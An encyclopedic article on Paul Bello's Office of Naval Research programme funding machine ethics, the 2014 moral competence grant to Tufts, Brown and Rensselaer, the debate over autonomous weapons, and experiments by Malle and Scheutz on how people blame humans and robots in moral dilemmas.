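# Paul Bello and the Office of Naval Research's funding of machine ethics

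## Bello's programme at the Office of Naval Research

In the early 2010s, the cognitive scientist Paul Bello ran the cognitive science programme at the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the US Navy's agency for funding science. In 2012 he wrote a call for research on the mental processes behind moral judgment and on ways to reproduce them in a computer. The call led to a five-year, $7.5 million university project on moral competence in robots, meaning their ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about a community's norms. Norms are rules about what one must, may or must not do in a given setting. The project belongs to machine ethics, the field that studies how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act.

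Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led the project. Bello matters to the field because he chose the research question, and his post also gave him a say in who received the money to answer it.

The fullest short account of Bello's career is *Human-Robot Interaction and Cognitive Architecture Research at the Naval Research Laboratory*, Brown University's flyer for a talk he gave there in March 2015. He took a bachelor's degree in computer and systems engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, with philosophy as a second major, then a master's in computer science and, in 2005, a doctorate in cognitive science. Before he managed research funding, he worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory on non-monotonic reasoning about obligations. Reasoning is non-monotonic when a new fact can overturn a conclusion already drawn. For example, someone who has promised to meet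 a friend ought to go, but that no longer holds if a stranger collapses in the street and needs help.

### What a program officer decides

ONR funds research through program officers, staff scientists who are each responsible for a field. They choose research themes, help judge proposals and oversee the resulting grants. Susan Chipman did this job for cognitive science before Bello, for 22 years according to the University of Colorado's short profile, *Susan Chipman*. In *An Alternative Career Path*, an essay for the Association for Psychological Science, Chipman contrasted ONR with the large civilian funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. An ONR project usually starts with a conversation between researcher and officer about whether their interests match. By the time the researcher submits a full proposal, funding is already very likely. Officers have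 "real power of decision", she wrote, and are accountable for getting something usable out of basic research in a reasonable time, "perhaps 30 years", and for pushing it towards practical use.

Larger grants come through a more formal process, the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department scheme that funds university teams. Program officers compete inside the department to have their topics included. Chipman "sold" at least two topics in her time and lost many other internal bids. She found it stressful to defend psychology in an agency where physical scientists and engineers made the important funding decisions. Her description fits the list of topics in the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2013 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, the 2012 announcement that opened the competition Bello entered. Of the eight topics that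 ONR handled, six concerned subjects such as random lasers, ocean noise and substitutes for rare elements. The two about the mind were memory during sleep and Bello's "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition". If Chipman's experience is a guide, Bello had to persuade colleagues from other sciences before any university saw his topic.

The announcement also describes how the department chose among applicants. Each topic had a "topic chief", in this case Bello, and applicants first sent him a white paper of at most four pages outlining their project. He could assess it alone or chair a panel. The main criteria were scientific merit, potential to advance understanding of the topic, and potential interest to the Defense Department. He then told applicants informally whether a full proposal was worth submitting, and could suggest changes to their team. Any eligible university could still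 submit a full proposal regardless of his advice.

The program officer and other government scientists judged the science in full proposals of up to 25 pages, and business staff then examined the costs. The researchers' qualifications now counted as much as each of the three earlier criteria, while facilities, links with other organisations and realistic costs counted for less. Government staff could take advice from outside academics but made the selections themselves. The panel reported to senior defence officials, who recommended awards to the officials authorised to make them. A topic chief therefore had most freedom at the start, when framing the question and steering applicants, and shared the later decisions with others. A successful team received a three-year grant, typically worth $1.25 million to $1.5 million a year, which the government could extend by two years if the early results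 justified it.

MURI money could pay only for basic research, which the Defense Department defines as systematic study aimed at understanding phenomena "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research, which develops useful devices, systems or methods, was excluded, so a team could not use a MURI grant to design a weapon or a finished robot. Applicants still had to describe the potential impact of their work on defence capabilities, and the department gave its own interest in the research the same weight as scientific merit. The grants were unclassified and went only to US universities; defence laboratories and companies could collaborate but could not receive MURI funds.

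### Why the Navy paid for models of the mind

Bello's programme specialised in cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the whole mind, including how perception, memory, reasoning and action work together. One of the best known is ACT-R, which Tehranchi, Oury and a colleague describe in a review as a theory of cognition in the form of a computer program.

ACT-R stores facts, such as "three plus four is seven", separately from if-then rules. When the goal is to answer a sum, one rule starts a memory search for the matching fact, and another types the answer once the fact is retrieved. Each rule takes about a twentieth of a second to run, and retrieval is quicker for facts that the model has used often or recently. The model can therefore predict how long a person will take to answer. It also predicts errors, and psychologists can compare both predictions with the results of people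 doing the same sum.

The same method works for someone reading a radar screen, which helps to explain the Navy's interest. The Office of Naval Research listed Bello as the contact on an undated fact sheet, *Hybrid Neurocognitive Architectures for Human Systems Design*, in which it reported more than 20 years of investment in cognitive architectures and two main returns. One was tutoring software in schools for the families of defence personnel, which can compare a student's steps with those of a model learner to locate the misunderstanding. The other was simulated operators, tested models of naval personnel that designers were using to try out new displays cheaply.

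These investments long predate Bello. Cognitive Science, the programme he took on, was already one of three in the agency's Cognitive and Neural Sciences Division in fiscal 1988, according to an Office of Naval Research booklet. Chipman later concentrated it on cognitive architectures and intelligent tutoring, because these set ONR apart from other federal funders. She also funded research on tutors that could hold a conversation, although an outside advisory committee thought the problem was too hard. Martha Evens, a computational linguist, later produced what Chipman called the first usable tutor of this kind, which taught medical students heart physiology.

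### From mental states to moral judgment

Under Bello the programme emphasised machines that understand other minds. The first research challenge in the Office of Naval Research (ONR) fact sheet, representing mental states, has several parts. A machine in a dialogue must see past literal meaning. For example, "Can you reach that valve?" is usually a request, but a listener has to consider what the speaker wants to recognise it as one. ONR also asked for systems that could recognise people's intentions as well as their activities. A camera system might correctly label a sailor's activity as "carrying a hose", but a useful teammate has to work out whether the sailor means to fight a fire or wash the deck. The architecture also had to form its own goals and revise them as events changed. Other challenges concerned memory for events and combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

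ONR gave military reasons for the programme. It wanted autonomous systems that could reason about adversaries in a changing battle, and machines that could replace people in dangerous work. It also hoped for interfaces that would track a user's beliefs and desires and adapt to them.

Moral judgment is absent from the fact sheet, but it was an explicit objective by October 2013. In *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, his slides for a European conference, Bello listed it among the programme's long-term scientific aims, alongside dialogue and mental-state reasoning. The applications he had in mind were artificial teammates, decision aids and robots that work with people. He named mental-state attribution (working out what another agent believes, wants and intends) as the programme's special focus.

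One of his examples shows why this is hard even for people. A philosophy professor sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet in class she keeps expecting less of her black students. Bello asked his audience what she believes, what she thinks she believes, and whether a black student should trust her. Her conduct conflicts with what she says, so a machine that only recorded what people said about themselves would often misjudge them.

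The programme's work was connected to morality through blame. A diagram that Bello borrowed from Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, tied blame to beliefs, desires, intentions, obligations and counterfactual reasoning, or reasoning about what would have happened had someone acted otherwise. If a sailor leaves a valve open and a compartment floods, observers will want to know whether he meant to do it, whether he knew the valve was open, whether checking it was his job, and whether closing it would have prevented the flood. A system that cannot represent his beliefs and intentions cannot tell sabotage from negligence, or negligence from bad luck. Bello argued that machines need a model of blame to understand what others think of their choices, according to *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, a page about the talk by EUCog, the European research network that hosted it. On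 this view, moral judgment was a demanding application of work the programme already funded.

### Grants before 2014

It is hard to establish how much research on morality Bello funded before the MURI project. The Brown University flyer lists "the cognitive science of moral judgment" among the subjects he supported at ONR, along with dialogue and the teaching of robots by human teammates. But the flyer dates from 2015, and the phrase may refer mainly to that project.

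Individual awards are hard to trace to Bello because researchers normally acknowledge the agency and grant number but not the programme officer. In *MIDCA*, Cox and Oates (2013) reported on an ONR grant for the year from June 2012. They studied metacognition, a system's monitoring and control of its own reasoning, and were combining existing programs into a first version of a new architecture. The topic and dates match Bello's programme, but the link to him is an inference, and the grant was not for moral reasoning.

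Malle is a more promising lead because he later worked on the moral competence project. In a 2015 paper on what people would expect of a morally competent robot, he acknowledged ONR grant N00014-14-1-0144. The second group of digits gives the fiscal year, 2014, so the grant is not evidence of earlier support. ONR may well have made smaller awards for moral reasoning before then, but these documents do not show how many there were or how much they were worth.

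### Bello's departure and the programme since

It is uncertain exactly when Bello joined and left ONR. He had joined by 2012, when the agency named him as topic chief, but the Brown University flyer gives no year for his arrival. According to the flyer, he moved to the Naval Research Laboratory "as of June 2013" to head its Interactive Systems group.

Other sources contradict, or at least complicate, that date. In October 2013 Bello still presented himself as ONR's director of computational cognitive science and AI. On 9 May 2014, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) said the new project was under his direction as ONR program officer. Defense One's *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (2014), from the same month, quoted him as director of the cognitive science programme. "June 2013" could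 be a mistake for June 2014, which would reconcile all four sources. He may also have held both roles for a time, which is plausible because the laboratory is part of ONR. Either way, he still represented the programme publicly when the universities announced the award, and he was at the laboratory by March 2015.

There he went back to building cognitive architectures. In his Brown talk, he introduced ARCADIA, a system organised around attention, which he thought most existing architectures handled poorly. He was still doing this work years later, when he wrote *Combining Perception with Structured Knowledge for Rich Causal Reasoning* (Bello, 2023), an ONR-sponsored laboratory report on causal reasoning in a cognitive architecture.

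It is not clear who took over the programme directly from Bello. By August 2024 Thomas McKenna was in charge, according to the Office of Naval Research's *ONR Program Officer Named AAAS Fellow for ‘Visionary Leadership’* (2024). McKenna joined ONR in 1988 and works mainly on computational neuroscience and on robots modelled on animals. He also served alongside Bello in the 2012 competition, as chief of the topic on memory and sleep.

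The programme is now called Cognitive Science for Human Machine Teaming. It had that name by 2020, when a notice of the same title from DEFTECH, a North Carolina defence technology office, invited proposals to it. The Office of Naval Research's current description, also titled *Cognitive Science for Human Machine Teaming*, keeps much of Bello's agenda. It lists cognitive architectures first among the research areas, and the goals still include natural dialogue and sensitivity to the intentions of human teammates. The programme also seeks research on how a machine could, by observing others, acquire a theory of mind, the capacity to explain and predict what they do from their mental states, but the description does not list moral judgment.

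Some of ONR's money for this kind of work now comes through Science of AI, a wider scheme that McKenna coordinates. ONR's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), included the cognitive science programme as one of five areas open to applicants. The scheme helped to pay for *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), a study of how accuracy, informativeness and causal relevance affect the beliefs that people attribute to others. Bello had singled out two kinds of mental-state reasoning in 2013, belief ascription and the recognition of intentions.

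## The 2012 call, the 2014 award and the Navy's reasons

### What the call asked for

Bello was the only topic chief for "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition", which takes up one page of the Office of Naval Research's 2012 announcement. He began by observing that people make moral judgments whenever they decide something that affects another person's welfare. He wrote that the consequences can be serious in medicine, politics and law, "and especially warfare".

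He then summarised recent findings in cognitive science. Moral judgment seemed to draw on abstract reasoning about what people think and want, emotional reactions, and the ability to foresee an action's consequences. Other researchers were studying the everyday concepts behind these judgments, such as the self, freedom and responsibility.

Bello wanted a team to organize these findings and build them into a cognitive architecture. Existing architectures could already represent much of what moral judgment requires, including time, action, uncertainty, beliefs and intentions.

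The stated objective was "commonsense moral cognition", with explanations to match, especially where rules such as those of war "don't adequately determine a unique course of action". For example, if two sailors have equally urgent injuries and a robot can reach only one in time, a duty to care for the wounded applies to both and does not settle which one to help.

Applicants had to promise a working proof of concept. Bello suggested planning in situations where teammates are hurt. His two examples, neither of which involves a weapon, were robots working with people on shipboard damage control, such as fighting fire and flooding, and robots helping to evacuate casualties from the front line.

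The call also listed trust as "an area of intense interest". Bello asked whether people would trust a system more if it reproduced some of the variation in human moral judgment and explained itself in everyday terms than if it applied a strict calculus or a fixed list of permissions, obligations and prohibitions.

These systems could act differently if a robot had to choose between freeing one trapped sailor, who would otherwise die, and closing a hatch, which would cut the risk of death for each of 40 others by five percentage points. A utilitarian calculus, which adds up the expected benefit to everyone, favours the hatch because it would save two lives on average (40 × 0.05) instead of one. A robot with a rule never to leave a casualty would free the trapped sailor. People would probably disagree about the right choice, and many would want to hear the robot's reasons.

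Bello's question combines two features, human-like variation and everyday explanation, so an experiment would have to separate them to find out which one leads people to trust a system. People's trust also doesn't show that the system deserves it. Some of the variation in human judgment comes from prejudice or carelessness, and a fluent explanation can make a bad decision easier to accept.

### Starting from ordinary people's moral concepts

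Bello and Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, had already argued for most of these premises in *On How to Build a Moral Machine*. The paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Topoi* in 2013, but an online index of philosophy papers lists it in a record dated 1 October 2012, eight days before the competition's first deadline.

Bello and Bringsjord addressed the paper to other researchers in machine ethics. They argued that any machine that makes moral judgments needs some notion of free will, of what a person is, and of who counts as a moral agent or a moral patient. A moral agent can be responsible for a wrong and a moral patient can suffer one, so a baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Philosophers have no agreed account of these concepts, and Bello and Bringsjord did not expect them to reach one. They therefore had little hope for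 a machine that would always do the right thing under some general ethical theory and also explain itself in terms its human partner could understand.

Their tentative solution was to study the concepts ordinary people use and how those concepts depend on the structure of the human mind. This meant working with computer models of human cognition. They thought much of philosophical ethics relied instead on rational-actor models, which assume an idealised decision maker who consistently chooses the best means to its ends.

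Bello and Bringsjord tried the method on people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. They started with an earlier program, by Bello and others, that modelled mindreading, or the attribution of mental states. They added constraints from research on psychological distance, which suggests that people think about remote things more abstractly than near ones. Someone moving house next year might think of it as a fresh start, but think about boxes and tape if the move is tomorrow. They hypothesised that much of the variation in people's answers comes from the interplay between mindreading and the way the mind organises concepts. They presented their results as initial.

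The overlap with the call is extensive. Both texts describe work that builds on everyday concepts of the self and responsibility, uses cognitive architectures as its tool, and must produce explanations that people can follow. Both also express doubt that a strict ethical theory is the best place to start.

One objection is that a model of how people judge does not establish how a machine ought to judge. A machine that faithfully copied the everyday reactions of the professor in Bello's slides, for example, would copy her racial bias. Bello and Bringsjord could reply that building a machine on a moral theory is no safer while philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, and that a machine whose reasons nobody can follow makes a poor teammate. That is a fair case for using ordinary concepts to make a machine intelligible, but it does not settle how the machine should act when ordinary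 judgment is wrong.

### The reasons Bello gave in public

Bello presented his case to European researchers on 24 October 2013 and to American reporters the following spring, focusing mainly on robots without weapons. His slides called moral considerations "pervasive in military operations" and listed disaster relief, search and rescue, and medical robotics as activities of interest. He argued that targeting should not be the focus of the discussion and said there was no foreseeable plan to remove humans from decisions about lethal force. He told Defense One that even an unarmed robot might have to choose whom to evacuate or treat first in a disaster.

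His scientific complaint was that existing systems were "point solutions". Researchers had translated particular regulations, the law of armed conflict and rules of engagement (a military's instructions on when its personnel may use force) into a form a computer could apply. According to the slides, none of the results had anything like general moral competence or common sense. He made the same point in *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong*, a WORLD magazine article about the grant. He said the rules of engagement and humanitarian law are explicit, but soldiers and robots will also meet "gray areas" that those rules and laws do not cover.

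The narrowness of those systems had an advantage, because a formal rulebook is easier to inspect than a model of common sense. If a robot breaks an encoded rule, an engineer can look for the faulty line or sensor reading. A system that weighs many considerations may cope with more situations but is harder to test. In his slides, Bello acknowledged a need for rigorous ways to test advanced autonomy.

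He also argued from safety. The slides credit a Professor Whitby with the formula "dumb autonomy = dangerous autonomy", which Bello accepted for some cases, especially where machines work closely with people. He described his job as making autonomy "less dumb" and interactions with humans more fluent. On a damaged ship, for example, a robot that could find the shortest route to a fire but could not recognise that a man lying in the passage was injured would be a hazard to the crew it was supposed to help.

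Finally, Bello thought it was too late to debate whether anyone should build machines that deal with moral questions, because people were already building them, and that the useful question was how to limit the harm. In the Defense One interview he pointed to Google's self-driving cars, which were already legal in several states while researchers were "playing catch-up" on the ethics and the law. He did not want the military to be "caught similarly flat-footed" where lives were at stake. His argument is a good reason to study the problem early but a weaker reason to stop asking whether to build such machines, since a large funder of research helps determine how quickly they arrive.

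### The directive on autonomous weapons

One of Bello's stated reasons does not fit the dates. In his slides, he calls the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the "motivator" for the research and says that the research vision "responds directly" to it. The directive set rules for developing and using weapons with autonomous functions and aimed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

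The department issued the directive on 21 November 2012. White papers for Bello's topic had been due on 9 October, so he wrote the call before the directive was final. Applicants could still take account of it in their full proposals, due on 10 December. Bello may have known that a directive was coming, but the call does not mention one. The directive probably gave him a timely way to justify a programme he already wanted for scientific reasons.

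The directive also fits only loosely in substance, because it governs weapons and Bello's main examples were unarmed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that the current version does not apply to unarmed platforms. A damage-control robot could therefore make life-and-death choices without being subject to the directive.

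Some reporting in 2014 also overstated the directive's force. Defense One wrote that the US military "prohibits lethal fully autonomous robots". When the department revised the directive in January 2023, the responsible official, Michael Horowitz, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He called the revision "not a major policy change".

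The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) still requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. They must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). The revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through before approving a weapon, and a working group to oversee the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on development.

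On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December there was no clear public sign of a new version.

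The CSIS paper argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. That change would matter for research like Bello's, because the same software for reasoning about people's intentions could help a rescue robot or form part of a targeting system.

### The award and the team

The universities announced the moral competence project in May 2014. It received $7.5 million, the maximum under Bello's call, which allowed an average of $1.5 million a year for five years and up to six funded faculty members.

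The project almost certainly came out of the fiscal 2013 competition, although the public record is incomplete. On 31 May 2013 the Department of Defense (2013) announced 15 awards for the topics run by the Army and the Navy, worth $105 million in total and $7 million on average. Universities had submitted 193 white papers and then 43 full proposals, so about one full proposal in three succeeded. The release does not list the projects, and at least one of the 16 topics received no award, so the totals alone do not show whether Bello's topic was funded.

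The next year's list, the Department of Defense's *DOD to Award $167 Million in Research Funding*, is more specific. It covers the fiscal 2014 competition and does not include the moral competence project. Most likely, the department selected the project in 2013 and then took several months to agree terms, since the 2013 awards still depended on negotiation with the universities. If the ONR grant number that Malle later cited belongs to the project, it would fit this sequence, because fiscal 2014 began in October 2013.

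Scheutz, who directed the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts, was the principal investigator, and Malle and Bringsjord were co-investigators. Malle's group at Brown would study how moral competence works in people and later test the team's robots on them. At Rensselaer, Bringsjord and Naveen Govindarajulu, a postdoctoral researcher, would express moral reasoning in formal logic. Their colleague Mei Si, who builds computer models of emotion, would help them represent feelings such as vengefulness. The team would then combine these elements in a working architecture for robots.

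Defense One also listed Yale and Georgetown among the universities receiving money. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute specified that Joshua Knobe of Yale and John Mikhail of Georgetown were consultants. Knobe is an experimental philosopher known for showing that people's moral views affect whether they call an action intentional. Mikhail is a legal scholar who has compared moral knowledge to the grammar of a language. Both suited a project about ordinary moral concepts, and Bello's slides had named experimental philosophers among those whose insights the field needed.

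Bringsjord was thus both Bello's co-author and a recipient of the grant, but this is not evidence of how the department chose among the proposals.

In an interview published by Brown University (2014), Malle said a morally competent robot would know and follow norms, notice when others broke them, and have the vocabulary to justify its own conduct or apologise for it. He expected this to take a network of processes for perception, learning, decision-making and communication, rather than a single algorithm or "moral module". Bello's call had described moral judgment in people in much the same way.

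Malle's examples were civilian. In one, a rescue robot hears a child and an older adult crying under the rubble and has to decide which voice to follow. In another, a cancer patient begs a medical robot for more morphine while the supervising doctor can't be reached. Bringsjord spoke of war, where he thought no set of rules written in advance could cover every situation. Rensselaer illustrated the project with a robot medic on the battlefield.

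### The debate in 2014

The announcement came as the United Nations was discussing autonomous weapons. A year earlier Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. That week at the UN, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and critic of such weapons, was debating Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology on whether morality can be built into machines.

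In the Defense One article, Sharkey doubted that the Navy's project would produce a moral robot. He said that morality requires moral agency, and for that "we need to understand others and know what it means to suffer". He said a robot with ethical rules "won't really care" and will only follow its designer's idea of ethics. He accepted the example of a robot scheduling help for wounded soldiers, but said it would be "deeply troubling" if the military extended such a system to weapons that make the decision to kill.

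Wendell Wallach, who chaired a study group on technology and ethics at Yale, distinguished between "operational morality" and "functional morality". A machine has operational morality when its designers can foresee every situation and program a suitable response. It has functional morality when it has to apply some ethical reasoning of its own in situations its operator could not predict. Full moral agency is a further step. Sharkey's objection about caring counts against a claim to full agency, but the abilities on Malle's list are functional. A robot could detect that it had broken a norm, and explain why, without feeling anything.

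A machine without feelings might not be able to do this reliably. If people handle the grey areas well partly because they care what happens to others, a robot might fail in the cases Bello wanted it to handle. His call made the influence of emotions on moral judgment a research subject, but modelling that influence would not give a robot emotions. Sharkey was also right that somebody has to choose the ethics. A designer who studies a community's norms relies less on personal views, but must still decide which community to study and what to do when its members disagree.

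Arkin was more optimistic. He was convinced that robots, though imperfect, could behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers, partly because they would follow the rules of engagement exactly. His group used deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, to turn the Geneva Conventions into constraints on a robot's actions. Critics said that no designer could anticipate every dangerous situation. Arkin replied, in a lecture quoted by WORLD, that a designer needs to encode only the situations a particular robot is likely to meet, and can add a default for everything else, which is that "you don't shoot" if the robot does not know what something is.

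That default makes sense for a weapon, because holding fire is usually the safer mistake. It is much less useful for Bello's unarmed robots. In Malle's example of two people under rubble, a rescue robot that does nothing when in doubt may leave both to die. Arkin's method therefore addresses some of the worries about armed robots but does not solve Bello's scientific problem. Wallach's view was closer to Bello's. He thought that robots might choose better than people because they can consider more courses of action, but he took Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which three simple laws keep going wrong, as a lesson in the limits of rules. He also said it was "not clear we have an answer".

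Sharkey's worry about weapons is harder to dismiss. Bello said that the systems he envisaged had much broader use in first response, rescue and medicine, but that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table". A robot "in theater", meaning in a combat zone, need not be armed and could be a medic, but Bello did not rule out weapons in that answer. The grant limited the team to basic research, but this could not rule out weapons either, because the work was unclassified and anyone could later apply the published results. The directive was not a firm barrier, since the Defense Department could change it without asking Congress. Heather Roff, a scholar at the University of Denver, called the lack of oversight "disconcerting".

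## What the project found about how people judge robots

### What a morally competent robot needs

Before the team could build moral competence into a robot, it had to define the term. In 2014 Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, started from a case like Malle's morphine example, in which a robot cannot reach the person who must approve the drug. A human carer might consider how bad the pain is, and whether she could justify breaking the rule afterwards. Scheutz and Malle argued that a robot able to handle such cases would need five components:

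- a "moral core" of concepts such as permitted, obligatory and forbidden, with words for them and knowledge of what usually happens to people who break norms
- perception and judgment, to notice violations (its own included) and work out who is to blame and how much
- representations of emotions such as empathy and resentment, which would help it predict how people will react
- planning and decision-making that treat norms as constraints and separate intended harm from harm that is only a foreseen side effect
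- communication, to understand moral language and to explain or justify what it did

They conceded that researchers did not agree on what moral competence is, even in humans. A year later, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz named norms, a moral vocabulary, judgment, decision-making and communication as the key elements, and no longer listed emotion separately. Malle told Brown University that, to build the vocabulary, his lab searched for moral terms in a thesaurus, lists of basic English and everyday conversation.

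### How people assign blame

Malle and two colleagues had also developed a theory of blame, which his lab began to put into a form a computer could use. The theory describes the questions an observer asks, and their order matters because each answer determines what the observer needs to know next.

Suppose a hospital patient receives ten times the proper dose of a drug. The observer first recognises that something has violated a norm, which *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) describes as the trigger for any moral judgment. The observer then asks whether the nurse caused the overdose. If the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle, attention shifts to the pharmacy. If the nurse did cause it, the observer asks whether she meant to.

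If the nurse gave the dose intentionally, blame depends on her reasons. Wanting to end unbearable pain may reduce it, but wanting an inheritance will not. If she gave the dose by accident, her reasons don't matter, and the observer asks whether she should and could have prevented the error. On this account, she deserves a good deal of blame if she skipped a required check, but little if her pump displayed a false reading.

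Bello had included Malle's diagram of blame in the slides for his 2013 talk. Scheutz and Malle argued that robots must know how people could blame them in order to give acceptable explanations. For example, a robot that gave the overdose because of a false reading should talk about the reading rather than its good intentions, since nobody had asked about its intentions.

The model also helps to interpret experiments. If people see a human and a robot deliberately make the same choice with the same result but blame them differently, the difference should come from the norms they apply to each or the reasons they accept from each.

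### A runaway train in a coal mine

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported the first comparison of this kind. In two online experiments, a total of 316 people read about a dilemma in which either a human or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" could sacrifice one person to save several. In the version the team used again the following year, four miners are trapped in a train without brakes. The human or robot can let them die or switch the train to a side track, where the train will kill one miner.

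Participants more strongly expected the robot than the human to sacrifice the one, and blamed the robot more than the human for failing to do so. They generally thought the human was permitted to sacrifice the one, but blamed the human more for doing it than for doing nothing. The paper's subtitle gives the conclusion that people "apply different moral norms" to humans and robots.

About 30% of participants dismissed the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. Most of the others justified their judgments of both agents in the same terms, such as how many people lived or died and whether the agent had a choice.

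Blame also depends on whether one person's death is the means of saving the others or a side effect. In a 2014 study where it was the means, Scheutz and Malle found that people blamed both humans and robots more for acting.

### Whether the robot's appearance matters

People who read about a "repair robot" may picture anything from a friendly film character to an industrial arm. So in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the mine story, with help from the design researcher Jodi Forlizzi and the psychologist John Voiklis. The agent was a human, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI. The text was identical for the two robots.

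They ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each participant 50 cents. Each person saw one agent make one decision, said whether it was morally wrong, and rated the agent's blame on a slider from none to the most possible. The table gives average blame for the human and the mechanical robot in the two experiments that found a difference. The text-only version did not show what the robot looked like.

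| Experiment | Agent | Blame for sacrificing one | Blame for letting four die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with pictures (633 people in all) | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Experiment 3, text only (423 people in all) | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| | Robot | about 26 | about 26 |
| Experiment 3, with a picture | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

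The figures for Experiment 1 come from participants who read the neutral wording that the agent "switches" the train. When the text instead said that the agent directed the train toward the single miner, the difference in how participants judged the human and the robot disappeared.

Experiment 2, the largest with 941 people, did not replicate the result. Participants blamed every agent more for acting, including the mechanical robot. Malle and Scheutz reported this and ran Experiment 3 to check, changing the story so that the agent drops a heavy cart on the track to slow the train. The difference returned, but the statistical support was weak. By convention, researchers call a result significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when no real difference exists. The comparison with pictures missed that threshold, at 8%. Malle and Scheutz gave 3.1% for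 the text-only comparison, but the test statistic they printed corresponds to about 6% on the usual two-sided test.

Malle and Scheutz's conclusion about appearance is even weaker. People blamed the humanoid robot and the AI in the same pattern as they blamed humans, so the researchers concluded that people judge only a mechanical-looking robot differently. But when they compared the two robots directly in Experiment 1, the difference was not significant (11%). They called the conclusion tentative, and it is better read as a hypothesis. If it is right, designers have a reason to be careful with human-like faces, which may lead people to credit a robot with moral abilities it lacks.

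The paper also provides some evidence about Bello's earlier grants. Tufts University lists it among the moral competence project's publications, but the paper acknowledges a different ONR grant, number N00014-13-1-0269. By the agency's numbering, the award dates from fiscal 2013, which suggests ONR was supporting some of this team's work before the MURI money arrived.

### A drone strike with a child in the blast zone

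Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky* (2017), studied the question in a military setting. They acknowledged the same ONR grant that Malle had cited in 2015, and Scheutz and Malle's 2014 paper confirms that it was the project's MURI grant. They took their story from the film *Eye in the Sky*. In the story, commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

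The team recruited 720 people through Mechanical Turk for Study 1. It excluded those who rejected the premise that a machine can make moral decisions, who were 29% of the people judging the AI and 51% of those judging the drone. Few of the remaining participants called either decision wrong. More people thought the pilot was wrong to cancel (26%) than to launch (15%). For the two machines, more thought it was wrong to launch (28%) than to cancel (20%).

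Blame followed the same pattern. After the team removed the overall differences between agents and between decisions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame on a 100-point scale for cancelling than for launching, and the machines received 7.2 points less. The difference in blame (cancelling minus launching) was therefore about 14 points higher for the pilot than for the machines. This effect is small by the usual standards of psychology (about a fifth of a standard deviation).

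This difference could mean that people think a human has a stronger duty to launch, or that they accept different justifications from humans and machines. To separate these explanations, the team asked new participants what the agent should do before revealing what it did. Support for launching hardly differed, averaging 83.0% for the pilot, 83.1% for the AI and 80.0% for the drone. Yet in Study 2, with 549 participants, the blame gap between pilot and AI reappeared and was slightly larger.

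The remaining explanation was justification. Malle and colleagues proposed that people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, so he is more justified in launching, which his superiors approved, than in cancelling against their wishes. People may see a machine as outside that chain. Study 3, with 556 participants, tested the idea by giving some pilots full authority to decide. The extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, as the explanation predicts, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. When the team called the drone "autonomous" only once, the gap between drone and pilot also shrank and was no longer significant.

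These results weaken the simplest interpretation of the mine experiments, that people want machines to be utilitarian. People blamed the human more than the robot for sacrificing one person to save several in the mine, but blamed the human less for a similarly structured decision in the drone story, apparently because he had orders. A fuller version of the paper, published in 2019, kept the conclusion that people apply the same norms to humans and machines but blame them differently.

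Malle and colleagues inferred that designers who want people to judge a machine as they judge a human must place it explicitly within social relationships and norms. But a military could use this advice to make the public more willing to excuse a machine that kills a child, on the grounds that it was following orders.

### Norms that change with the setting

Dilemmas like these involve one or two norms that nearly everybody shares, but most of the norms a robot would meet apply only in particular settings. Shouting is normal at a football match but forbidden in a library, except in an emergency such as a fire. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* explains that learning such norms is useful in practice because people are far more predictable to anyone who knows which ones they follow.

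In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (2017), Vasanth Sarathy, Scheutz, Malle and colleagues studied how people represent the norms of particular settings. They then asked how a machine could learn those norms from people's answers while keeping track of where each one applies. They presented the experiments as initial work.

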